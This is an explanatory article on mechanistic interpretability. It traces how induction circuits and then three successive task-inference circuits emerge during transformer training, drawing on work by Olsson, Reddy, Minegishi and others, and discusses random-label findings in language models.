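# How transformer circuits change in phases during training when a model learns to infer tasks from context

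## What is a circuit, and what do induction heads leave unexplained?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it predicts a large body of text well. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still adapt its predictions to information in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This lets it pick up a task from a few examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a language model can complete with "Yellow".

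Training must have put something in the weights that makes this possible. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, has a good account of one such mechanism, used for copying. It has a much less complete account of how a model works out which task the examples show.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each position in the text, and every layer adds its output to that total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added, while the stream itself does no processing.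 The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so one position can hold several pieces of information at once, such as the identities of its own token and the one before it. After the last layer, the network turns the stream at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Raising a token's logit makes the model more likely to predict it.

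Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream *x* at every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying *x* by a matrix of learned weights. The query at position *i* and the key at position *j* together determine how much position *i* draws on position *j*. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention weight is

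A(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j), where q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j,

and the head then adds to the stream at position *i* the vector

W_O Σ_j A(i, j) W_V x_j.

The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. In a language model, *j* runs only over position *i* and the positions before it. When A(i, j) is large, the head "attends" from *i* to *j*. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula separates cleanly into two parts. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information is moved and what effect it has at the destination.

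MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers apply a non-linear function to each position separately. They hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues, who left MLP layers out of their small models, say they had much less success understanding these layers. MLP layers matter here because they seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that experiments on GPT models traced the recall of facts to MLP layers in the middle of the network.

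### Circuits, and how to test for them

A circuit is a set of connected components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, that carry out an identifiable computation. When researchers call something a circuit, they are claiming that its components causally contribute to the model's output. They test this by intervening on the network and observing what changes. A map of where a head attends may suggest a circuit but can't confirm it, because a head can attend to the right token and still contribute nothing to the answer.

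Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average. For example, if a model continues "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat", and setting one head's output to zero makes the probability of "sat" collapse on the same text, that head was helping to produce it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares this to knocking out a gene. The paper also describes two ways ablation can mislead. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may show little effect. In a model with MLP layers, removing a head can also disrupt later neurons simply by shifting their input away from its usual level.

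Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. In Kendiukhov's example, the copied activation comes from one component during a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and replaces the same component's activation during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching can show that a single component is enough to change the answer, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs that component.

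Both tests work as well on a partly trained model as on a finished one. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy, or checkpoint, is a working model they can test. The spacing of checkpoints limits what researchers can conclude about how quickly a circuit formed. If a circuit is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, it will seem to have appeared suddenly, even if it grew gradually in between.

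A model can draw an answer from associations that training stored in its weights or from information in the prompt. Completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" relies on a stored association. This is called in-weights learning, and it needs no examples in the prompt. To complete "dax: 4, wug: 7, dax:" with "4", the model must use the prompt, because the pairing exists only there. It is often hard to tell from a model's output which source it used. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Induction Heads* that each item in earlier experiments kept the same label throughout, so a model could either memorise the pair or copy the label from the context.

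### The induction circuit

The best understood mechanism of in-context learning is a circuit that completes repeated sequences. If a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, the circuit predicts [B]. For example, if each word is one token and "Mrs Dursley" has appeared earlier in a passage, the circuit predicts "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again.

A single attention layer cannot do this properly. At the position of "Dursley", the residual stream entering the layer holds only "Dursley" and perhaps some information about position. The key is computed from this stream, so it doesn't record that "Mrs" came just before. A head at the second "Mrs" therefore cannot identify "Dursley" as the word that followed the first. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models use a cruder method, copying an earlier token to places where general statistics make it plausible, regardless of what came before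 it in the text.

A two-layer model avoids this problem. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at "Dursley" now holds "Dursley" and, in separate dimensions, "preceded by Mrs". In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the second "Mrs" from the token "Mrs", and forms its keys from the "preceded by" information. The best match is at "Dursley", the token after the earlier "Mrs", so the head attends there. Its value and output matrices then use that token's identity to raise the logit for "Dursley". This works because the previous-token head's output has shifted the induction head's keys by one position. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of dependence between heads K-composition.

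Nothing in this procedure depends on what A and B are. That gives a clean test, because the circuit should also work on random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language is no help. Take *s* random tokens and repeat them. An induction head at position *s* + *i*, where the *i*-th token occurs for the second time, should attend to position *i* + 1. The prefix-matching score of a head is the average attention it gives to the correct position:

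(1 / (s − 1)) Σ A(s + i, i + 1), summed over i from 1 to s − 1.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by this behaviour and by copying, which means the head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to. The definition does not specify how the head does this, and they report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head passes along the *position* of the previous A and the induction head attends to the token after it.

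The simple account of induction circuits is close to complete for the previous-token head but leaves out part of what the induction head does. In a comment published alongside the 2022 work, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of the increase in loss caused by ablation this reversed. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a simple match-and-copy rule reversed about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

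### The sudden change of 2022

Olsson and colleagues investigated how much of in-context learning such heads account for by following 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They defined in-context learning broadly, as the degree to which a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens early on. They measured it as the difference between the average loss (the prediction error) at the 500th token and at the 50th.

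In models with more than one layer, the score changed abruptly early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the advantage of the later token rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss) to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. After the change, the models with more layers got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

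In small models, there is good causal evidence that induction heads drive the improvement. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads one at a time in small models without MLP layers and found that almost all of the in-context learning depended on the induction heads. They also changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, even a one-layer model acquired in-context learning, and a two-layer model acquired it earlier than it had without the change. In small models with MLP layers, the ablations still show that induction heads contribute, but are less conclusive about whether they account for most of the in-context learning.

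For the large models the evidence is correlational. The researchers ran no ablations on them and had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each, so the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence. They also acknowledge a possible confound, which is that this may be when a network first learns to combine heads across layers at all, and induction heads may be only one of several mechanisms that become possible together. A flat score afterwards also doesn't show that the mechanism behind it stays the same.

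### A prompt that copying cannot answer

An induction head cannot complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" by copying, because the answer, Cairo, does not appear in the prompt. There is no earlier "Egypt" to match. If the head matches on the colon instead, it finds two earlier colons, followed by "Athens" and "Beijing", and copying either would be wrong. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) call such tasks abstractive, and tasks whose answer appears in the input extractive.

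The weights cannot supply the answer on their own either. They may well store the fact that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, but they also store many other facts about Egypt. With "Greece: euro, China: yuan, Egypt:" the right answer is "pound". The query is the same in both prompts and only the examples differ. So to answer, the model has to infer the relation from the examples (in-context learning) and combine it with knowledge stored during training (in-weights learning).

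Olsson and colleagues anticipated something like this. They suggested that induction heads in large models might match an earlier item that is merely similar to the current one, and they found heads that seemed to do so. One linked words in a sentence to their counterparts in a translation earlier in the text. Another classified phrases such as "April frog" and "blue cherry" by finding earlier phrases of the same type, and put about 65% of its attention in the right places. But the context already contained the correct label in the classification task and the sentence to be translated in the translation task. If a head matches Egypt to an earlier mention of Greece, it copies Athens. Producing Cairo instead takes a further step that match-and-copy does not include.

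The ability to infer relations may still grow out of induction heads during training, even if the trained model doesn't infer them by copying. Şahin and colleagues tested this by comparing two language models with a billion parameters each. They trained one normally. For the other, they excluded from the training loss every token that copying could predict, 31.7% of the total. The second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower, and its in-context learning score got worse during training, while the ordinary model's jumped. Yet its average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Those accuracies are low, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind. But the result suggests that the score used in 2022 mostly tracks copying, so the sudden jump is poor evidence about when a model learns to infer a task.

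Hendel and colleagues found that a language model can condense the examples in a prompt into a single internal activation, called a task vector, but they do not explain how the network forms it. Minegishi and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer the task from context and saw three circuits emerge in succession, whereas models trained on copying tasks had shown one abrupt change. How does training build a circuit that can infer "capital of" from two examples and apply it to a third country?

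## Which circuits appear when a small transformer must infer the task?

It is hard to observe how a language model learns to infer a task such as "capital of", because its training text mixes a vast number of tasks and nobody controls which of them can be solved by copying. Minegishi and colleagues therefore designed an artificial task, called in-context meta-learning, in which copying rarely gives the answer, and trained a transformer with only two attention layers on it. Over many training sequences, the model learns to work out from a prompt which of several sets of answers applies.

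### The in-context meta-learning task

A toy version has two tasks, four items and four labels. Each task gives every item a label, and the pairings are arbitrary.

| Item | Label in task A | Label in task B |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 1 | 2 |
| hat | 2 | 3 |
| key | 3 | 4 |
| shoe | 4 | 1 |

The model receives a few item-label pairs from one task, followed by a query item, and must give the query's label under that task. For example, the answer to "cup 1, hat 2, shoe" is 4 under task A, and the answer to "cup 2, hat 3, shoe" is 1 under a different task. Neither prompt contains its answer or an earlier "shoe" for an induction head to match. The query alone narrows the answer to 4 or 1, and the model must use the examples to choose between them. The pair "cup 1" occurs only in task A, so it identifies the task.

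The real experiment has the same form. Each sequence consists of N item-label pairs and a query:

x₁, ℓ₁, x₂, ℓ₂, …, x_N, ℓ_N, x_q, ?

All the labels in one sequence come from the same task. By default there are 3 tasks, 64 item classes and 32 labels, with 4 pairs per sequence. Each task assigns labels to classes at random, and these assignments stay fixed throughout training. Each label covers two classes on average. The model therefore has 192 pairings to store in its weights (64 for each task), and uses the prompt to identify which 64 apply. This is task recognition, which means identifying a task the model has already learned rather than learning a new mapping from the prompt.

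A single item-label pair identifies the task about 94% of the time. In the remaining cases, another task gives that item the same label. Four pairs almost always identify the task, so the difficulty lies in building a circuit that can use them.

An item is a vector rather than a word. Each class *k* has a fixed random vector μ_k with 63 numbers, and every appearance of the class is a slightly different version of it:

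x = (μ_k + εη) / √(1 + ε²),

where η is fresh random noise and ε sets how much it matters. At the default ε = 0.1, two versions of the same class are almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Another 65 numbers record the token's position. Minegishi and colleagues place each sequence at a random starting point among these 65 positions, which encourages the model to learn rules about relative position, such as "the token before this one".

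Copying can work only if the query's class appears among the examples, and the researchers deliberately put it there with probability p_B. The default is p_B = 0, but the class can still appear by chance. This would happen in about 6% of sequences if every class were equally likely at every position. The model can't memorise whole sequences instead of inferring the task, because there are more than a billion ways to fill the five item positions.

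### The model

The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP classifier with 128 hidden units. Minegishi and colleagues call the transformer attention-only because it has no MLP layers between the attention layers. The classifier converts the residual stream at the query's position into a probability for each of the 32 labels.

The classifier receives input only from the query's position, so anything the model uses from the examples must reach that position through the model's two attention layers. A label can move there directly in either layer. Alternatively, the first layer can combine an item and its label at another position, and the second can move the combined information to the query's position. Because there are so few routes, a map of the attention weights shows a lot about what information the prediction can depend on.

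Training uses plain stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 sequences and a learning rate of 0.01. After each batch, the weights move a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of that step. The loss is cross-entropy, computed only on the prediction for the query. It is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

### The copying task it extends

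The sequence format and most of the architecture come from *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024). In Reddy's task, each class keeps one label, and at least one of the examples (eight by default) belongs to the query's class, so the model can either memorise each class's label or copy the label from a matching example.

To tell these apart, Reddy tested the model on two kinds of sequence. The first kind drew its classes at random from a large set, so the query's class was unlikely to be among the examples and the model had to rely on its weights. The second kind used only classes that were new to the model and had randomly assigned labels, so the model had to get the query's label from the prompt.

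Reddy then looked at how the second ability develops, using training data that included many sequences of new classes. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first and then jumped to 100%. The attention maps had no clear structure before the jump but showed both steps of the induction circuit afterwards.

The slow rise came from a cruder strategy, in which the model guessed among the labels in the prompt. With 32 possible labels and eight in the prompt, this raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Reddy measured how often the model predicted a label from the prompt and how much the query attended to the labels, and both had increased before the induction circuit appeared.

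This guessing seems to help the induction circuit form. Reddy tested this with only eight labels, all of which appeared in every prompt, so choosing among the prompt's labels was no better than choosing among all labels. In a simplified version of the network, only two of six training runs then found the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a worse one. The full network also learned to copy reliably only when there were more labels than the prompt contained. In another test, Reddy prevented the query from favouring label positions in general, and the jump still occurred. The slow phase therefore probably helped through what the classifier learned about labels, and the attention pattern that came with it was unnecessary.

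Reddy summarised the process in a simplified model with three parameters, which represent attention to the previous token, the match between the query and an earlier item, and how well the classifier reads off a label. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the training of induction heads with three quantities that correspond exactly to these parameters.

Minegishi and colleagues can recover the copying task in their set-up by using a single task and setting p_B = 1, so that the query's class always appears once among the examples. Accuracy then rises in one jump as an induction circuit forms. This result serves as a control because the kind of network and the training procedure are the same, so the extra phases that appear with three tasks must come from the task.

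### The three phases

With three tasks, accuracy climbs to a plateau at 30–40%, then to a second at about 75%, and finally to 100%. The loss falls each time. To mark the boundaries, Minegishi and colleagues compare the accuracy at each step *t* with the accuracy 100 steps later:

ΔAccuracy(t) = Accuracy(t + 100) − Accuracy(t).

A boundary lies where this exceeds 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. At exactly that rate, going from 35% to 75% would take 1,600 steps. That is short compared with the full runs, which *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop version of the work, plots up to about a million steps. The threshold is a convention and uses only accuracy. The attention maps help to show whether anything inside the model changes at the same moments.

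| Phase | Circuit | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-context | 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself |
| 2 | Semi-context | About 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself |
| 3 | Full-context | 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the labels |

In phase 1, the model uses the **non-context circuit**, in which the query's position attends mainly to itself in both layers. Minegishi and colleagues call this bigram attention, since a bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. The circuit does not use the examples, so at best it can learn the three possible labels of each class and pick one.

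This explains the height of the first plateau. Picking one of three labels should be right slightly more than a third of the time, because two tasks sometimes give a class the same label. If the labels are independent and equally likely, the expected accuracy is about 36%.

By this point the model has already memorised a lot. In the toy version, it would have learned that a shoe is 4 or 1 and that a cup is 1 or 2. But learning that "shoe 4" belongs with "cup 1" only becomes useful once the model can use the examples.

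In phase 2, the model uses the **semi-context circuit**. In the first layer, the query's position attends to the examples' labels, so its residual stream then holds both the query item and a mix of those labels. In the second layer, the position attends to itself, which keeps this information for the classifier.

The circuit doesn't use the items in the examples, so it can't match labels to items. Given "cup 1, hat 2, shoe", it would use only the query "shoe" and the labels 1 and 2, so the prompt "cup 2, hat 1, shoe" would provide nearly the same information. Accuracy still doubles to about 75%, because the labels alone provide some evidence about the answer.

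In phase 3, the model uses the **full-context circuit**. In the first layer, each label's position attends to the item just before it, so the stream there contains both the item and its label. Minegishi and colleagues call this pattern "chunk example". In the second layer, the query's position attends to the label positions, which gives it access to the complete pairs. The query's own item is still in the stream too, so the classifier can combine it with whatever the attention layers have gathered about the task.

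The paper describes the direction of chunk example inconsistently. Some passages have the item attending to its label, which is impossible because the item comes first and cannot attend to a later position. In the formula, the label at position 2k attends to the item at position 2k − 1, so information moves from the item to the label.

How the second layer uses the joined pairs to choose a task is less clear. An attention head adds up vectors, which can lose the pairing. If both layers gave every example the same fixed weight, the total at the query's position would contain all four items and all four labels, and swapping two of the labels would not change it. The attention weights therefore have to vary between examples to keep the pairing. A pair that fits a particular task might get more attention than one that doesn't. Attention maps averaged over many prompts would hide such differences,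 and a map for a single prompt would not explain them.

The full-context circuit shares its first layer with the induction circuit, and the previous-token head does the same job in both. In the second layer, an induction head needs an example that matches the query, whereas the full-context circuit usually has none and draws on all the pairs. Minegishi and colleagues suggest from this overlap that learning to copy contributes to the ability to infer tasks. That is plausible for this architecture, but they did not test whether training a model on copying first makes it learn the inference task faster. Şahin and colleagues found that a language model trained to copy less did almost as well on abstractive tasks, which suggests that any such help isn't essential in larger models.

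### Measuring the attention patterns

Minegishi and colleagues turn each attention pattern into a number to follow the circuits through training. In the formulas below, A(i, j) is again the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. Items occupy the odd positions and labels the even ones, and the query is at position 2N + 1, or 9 when there are four pairs. The last column gives the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly over every position it can attend to.

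| Metric | Formula | Score for even attention (N = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | A(2N + 1, 2N + 1) | 0.11 |
| Label attention | Σ A(2N + 1, 2k), summed over k from 1 to N | 0.44 |
| Chunk example | (1/N) Σ A(2k, 2k − 1), summed over k from 1 to N | 0.26 |

The bigram metric is the query's attention to itself. Label attention is the query's total attention to the labels. Chunk example is the average attention from a label to its own item.

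The metrics shift at the boundaries between phases. When accuracy first rises, the bigram metric is high in both layers. At the start of phase 2, the bigram metric falls sharply in the first layer and stays high in the second, while label attention rises in the first layer. At the start of phase 3, chunk example rises in the first layer and label attention rises in the second. Minegishi and colleagues drew the boundaries from accuracy alone, so the shared timing is good evidence that the jumps in accuracy and the changes in attention are linked.

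A fall in the bigram metric and a rise in label attention in the same layer shouldn't count as two independent findings. The query's attention in a layer always sums to one, so when it attends less to itself, it must attend more to other positions. The chunk example metric is different because it measures attention from the label positions, which the other two metrics don't measure.

The metrics are also better evidence of changes in attention than of sharply focused heads. In the workshop version, the plots' scales run to only about 0.4 for label attention and 0.3 for chunk example, close to the scores for even attention, 0.44 and 0.26. A label attention of 0.4 therefore doesn't show that a head singles out the labels, since a head with no preference would score slightly higher. It does show that the query has stopped attending mainly to itself, which lets in information from the examples.

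Even a sharp pattern would leave the causal question open.

### Training with one circuit's attention

Minegishi and colleagues tested the link between the circuits and accuracy by training new networks with restricted attention. Before training each network, they removed every attention connection except those that belong to one phase. A network restricted to the phase 1 circuit, for example, could use only the attention from the query to itself. They compared each restricted network with one that could use all of the patterns they had identified.

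The network restricted to the phase 1 connections levelled off at the first accuracy plateau, and the one restricted to the phase 2 connections levelled off at the second. With only the phase 3 connections, the network went to 100% in a single jump, while the unrestricted network climbed through the plateaus in turn.

The experiment shows that each set of connections is sufficient for the accuracy of its phase. For example, a network can reach 75% with access to only the labels and the query. For the first two circuits, further training with the same connections did not raise accuracy, so the unrestricted network must have changed its attention to improve. In phase 1, this limit follows from the task itself, because the query alone does not determine which of three labels is right.

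The network that started with only the phase 3 connections learned the final solution without first learning the earlier ones. The semi-context circuit is therefore not a necessary step once a network has the right connections.

The experiment doesn't explain why the unrestricted network goes through the phases in this order. Removing the other connections also removes the competition between circuits, and the restricted network no longer has to learn that labels should attend to the items before them, which may be the slow part. The results are consistent with the earlier circuits forming first because they are easier to learn, and then helping the next circuit form, delaying it, or having no effect on it.

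When Reddy removed the benefit of guessing among the prompt's labels, most runs of the stripped-down network failed to find the induction solution. In that case, the early, inferior strategy of guessing seems to have helped the network reach the later one. This is compatible with the result from Minegishi and colleagues, because they supplied the right attention pattern, whereas Reddy's network had to learn it. An early strategy could help a network that still has to learn the final connections, even if it is useless to one that already has them.

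Each restricted network is a new network with its own weights, so its plateau shows what a given set of connections can achieve, but not that the unrestricted network relied on those connections when it reached the same accuracy. A more direct test would take a checkpoint of the unrestricted network from phase 2 and block the query's attention to the labels in the first layer. If accuracy then fell from 75% to the level of the first plateau, the semi-context circuit would be necessary at that point in training as well as sufficient. The close match in accuracy makes that outcome likely, but it can't rule out that the unrestricted network was also using something else.

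### A standard transformer and a loss on every label

The basic set-up shows clear plateaus in accuracy partly because it is simpler than a language model in several ways. With several heads per layer, for example, accuracy rises smoothly. Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether the circuits still form after two changes that make the experiment more like ordinary language-model training.

The first change was to use a standard transformer, which has MLP layers as well as attention layers. The MLP layers give the model more ways to store and transform information before it reaches the classifier, so it could have found a different solution. At 50,000 steps, the attention maps showed the semi-context combination of label attention and bigram attention. At 400,000 steps, the patterns were more complex, but chunk example was visible in the first layer and label attention had become clearer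 in the second. This is evidence that the later two circuits also appear in a standard transformer, and in the same order. Because the comparison uses only attention maps from two points in training, it is weaker evidence about the first phase and about how abruptly one circuit replaced the next.

The second change was to the loss. A language model learns to predict every token, whereas in the basic experiment the loss is computed only on the last label. When Minegishi and colleagues trained the model to predict every label in the sequence, it still learned in phases and ended with the same circuit, with chunk example in the first layer and label attention in the second.

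Accuracy never reached 100% in this version, and no model could have reached it, because the first label has no examples before it. The model can only guess which task applies, so it gets that label right about a third of the time. Even with perfect predictions for the other four labels, average accuracy would be about 87%.

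## How can labels help before the model learns which item each belongs to?

In phase 2, the small transformer answers about 75% of queries correctly from the query and the labels in the prompt, without using the items those labels belong to. The labels help even though the query's own label is usually missing from the prompt, because the model has already memorised which labels each item can have. The labels in the prompt make some of those candidates less likely than others.

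Minegishi and colleagues explain this as a process of elimination, and they tested it in a simplified setting where the argument is exact. The setting that produced the 75% plateau doesn't meet that argument's conditions, so the plateau needs a different explanation.

### Ruling out a candidate

The simplified setting has two tasks and as many labels as classes, so within a task each label belongs to exactly one class. No class has the same label in both tasks, and the classes in a prompt, including the query's, are all different.

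The toy version with cups, hats, keys and shoes meets all of these conditions. A shoe has label 4 under task A and label 1 under task B. In the prompt "cup 1, hat 2, shoe", the candidate label 1 appears in the examples. Under task B only a shoe can have label 1, and none of the examples is a shoe, so the prompt must come from task A and the answer is 4. The model can reach this answer without matching the 1 to the cup. In "cup 2, hat 3, shoe", neither candidate appears. Without the pairings, the labels 2 and 3 are equally compatible with both tasks, so the model has to guess.

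Accuracy therefore depends on how often the wrong candidate turns up. Suppose the prompt comes from task A and the query's label is *a* under task A and *b* under task B. Label *a* cannot appear among the examples, because it belongs only to the query's class. Label *b* belongs to exactly one other class under task A, and it appears if that class is among the examples. With K classes and four examples, there are C(K − 1, 4) ways to choose the examples' classes, and C(K − 2, 4) of them leave that class out. The probability that *b* appears is

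p = 1 − C(K − 2, 4) / C(K − 1, 4).

The fraction simplifies to (K − 5)/(K − 1), which gives p = 4/(K − 1). This is just the chance that one particular class out of K − 1 is among the four examples. The model is always right when *b* appears and right half the time otherwise:

accuracy = p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + 2/(K − 1).

| Classes (K) | Wrong candidate appears | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.1% | 78.6% |
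| 16 | 26.7% | 63.3% |
| 32 | 12.9% | 56.5% |

These values are also the best any model could achieve from the labels and the query alone. When neither candidate appears, the two tasks are equally likely to produce the labels in the prompt, so the labels provide no further evidence.

Minegishi and colleagues tested the formula on networks that had only the attention connections of the semi-context circuit. With 8, 16 and 32 classes, accuracy levelled off almost exactly at the calculated values. The formula has no adjustable parameters, so its agreement with all three results is strong evidence that these networks learned to use nearly all the information in the labels.

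Elimination uses labels in the opposite way to copying, because it treats a candidate's presence in the prompt as evidence against that candidate. The classifier must lower the logit of any candidate label that reaches the query's position. This only works if the network already knows the candidates, which it learns in phase 1.

### Where elimination stops working

In the default experiment, 64 classes share 32 labels. If label 7 appears among the examples, it could be the answer even if it came from a different class than the query's, because the two classes may share that label.

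Even without shared labels, elimination would be too weak to explain the plateau. With 64 classes, 64 labels and three tasks, it would raise accuracy only from about 33% to about 36%, because the wrong candidate labels would rarely appear in the four examples.

A better explanation for the default setting may be that the same label is common in one task and rare or absent in another. Minegishi and colleagues suggest in their introduction that the model may first identify tasks from the set of labels. The calculation that follows is an inference from their settings that they did not make or test.

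Suppose each task assigns every class a label drawn independently at random from the 32. The chance that a particular label belongs to no class in a task is (31/32)^64, or about 13%. A typical task would have about 4 labels with no class, 9 with one class, 9 with two, and 10 with three or more. The labels in each group would differ from task to task.

An absent label can rule out a whole task. If the prompt contains a label that no class has under task B, the prompt cannot come from task B. For any given wrong task, the chance that at least one of four different labels rules it out is

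1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 0.43.

The labels would rule out both wrong tasks in only about 18% of prompts. If the model used only this evidence and otherwise guessed among the remaining tasks, its accuracy would be about 54%. To reach 75%, it would also have to use differences in how common the labels are.

Let n_τ(ℓ) be the number of classes that have label ℓ under task τ. If the examples are independent and all classes are equally likely, an example from task τ has label ℓ with probability n_τ(ℓ)/64. By Bayes' rule, with the three tasks equally likely in advance,

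P(task τ | labels) ∝ n_τ(ℓ₁) × n_τ(ℓ₂) × n_τ(ℓ₃) × n_τ(ℓ₄).

For example, a label that belongs to four classes under task A and one under task B multiplies the odds of task A over task B by four. A label that is absent from a task reduces that task's probability to zero. In nearly all cases, the best strategy is then to give the query the label it has under the most probable task. This strategy is 75–80% accurate by a rough hand calculation, which is close to the observed plateau. A simulation could give a more reliable figure.

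An attention layer is well suited to this computation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term for each label, and an attention head adds up contributions from different positions. One head could therefore bring the evidence for all three tasks to the query's position without any information about the examples' items. The attention maps are compatible with this, but they don't show what the network does with the labels it collects.

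The explanation depends on how the experiment's code assigns labels. The paper describes the labels as "randomly assigned", but that could also mean that every label gets exactly two classes in every task. The counts would then all be equal, and the labels would provide almost no information about the task. Even an ideal strategy that used only the labels and the query would score little more than a third. But the network restricted to the phase 2 connections also reached the second plateau, so the labels must have provided much more information than that. Equal counts are therefore unlikely, though only checking the code could confirm this.

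Training on tasks with equal label counts would test the explanation directly. If differences in label frequency produce the second plateau, it should then fall close to the first or disappear. Changing the number of classes is a less decisive test because more classes would weaken the evidence from labels under either explanation. Minegishi and colleagues found that phase 2 disappears with 128 or more classes, which they explain with their elimination formula. With 128 classes and independent draws, four labels would rule out a given wrong task in about 7% of prompts instead of 43%.

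### What happens when the labels are shuffled

Under both explanations, the semi-context circuit should still work if the labels in a prompt swap places. Minegishi and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the labels among the four examples. In the toy version, "cup 1, hat 2, shoe" could become "cup 2, hat 1, shoe", and the model would still have to answer 4. They measured accuracy on the shuffled prompts throughout training but never trained the model on them.

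Accuracy on the shuffled prompts rose when the semi-context circuit formed, so the model had learned to use the labels even when most of them were next to the wrong items. This result and the attention maps are good evidence that the improvement in phase 2 does not depend on how labels are paired with items. The result doesn't show whether the model uses elimination or label frequencies, because shuffling leaves the set of labels unchanged.

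The test would be harder to interpret in phase 3. A random rearrangement of four labels leaves one in its original place on average, and a single correct pair usually identifies the task. The other pairs will mostly fit no task, so they provide little evidence for a wrong one. A full-context circuit could therefore, in principle, recover the task from a pair left intact. Good performance on shuffled prompts wouldn't prove that a fully trained model still relied on the semi-context circuit.

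Shuffling also disrupts the context much less than replacing each label with a random one. In the default setting, random replacements drawn evenly from all 32 labels would be unrelated to the task. A circuit that relies on the set of labels would lose the information it uses and could give wrong answers.

### Random labels in language models

The shuffled-label result resembles a well-known finding about language models. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the labels in prompts with random ones only slightly reduced performance across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. For example, a model might see film reviews randomly labelled "positive" or "negative" and still classify a new review well. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that circuits similar to the semi-context circuit explain this.

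The idea is plausible because label names can identify a task for a language model. The words "positive" and "negative" suggest that the task is to judge sentiment, whichever reviews they follow. The model can then classify the query using what it learned about sentiment in training. As in phase 2, it would recognize the task without pairing each review with its label. But the artificial labels in phase 2 have no meaning, so they can reveal the task only through where and how often they occur.

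If a language model used only the labels and the query, it should respond to changes in the examples as follows.

| Change to the examples | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the task's own set | Little change, if the label names reveal the task |
| Every label flipped to its opposite | Answers still follow the usual meanings |
| Labels replaced by unrelated words, such as "foo" and "bar" | Guessing between the new labels |
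| Example texts replaced by unrelated text | Little change |

The first prediction matches what Min and colleagues found, but their other results go against the last one. They found that the kind of text in the examples and the overall format of the prompt also matter. A circuit that ignored the examples' texts would not be affected by the kind of text. When the model had no information about the possible labels, random English words in their place also worked significantly better than no labels. Those words don't indicate the correct label set, so at least part of the benefit must come from something else, such as the format.

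Later work also disputes how little the pairing matters. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo et al., 2022) re-examined the original experiments with new measures of how much correct pairing contributes, and found that models were insensitive to pairing in some experimental settings but not others. A small average drop can therefore hide cases in which correct labels matter a great deal.

Flipped labels are a harder test than random ones. With two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so the examples don't consistently support either the usual mapping or its opposite. A model that uses the pairs could then fall back on its existing knowledge and still answer correctly, so good performance with random labels doesn't rule out that the model uses them. If every label is flipped, all the examples support the opposite mapping, and a model that follows them should reverse its answers.

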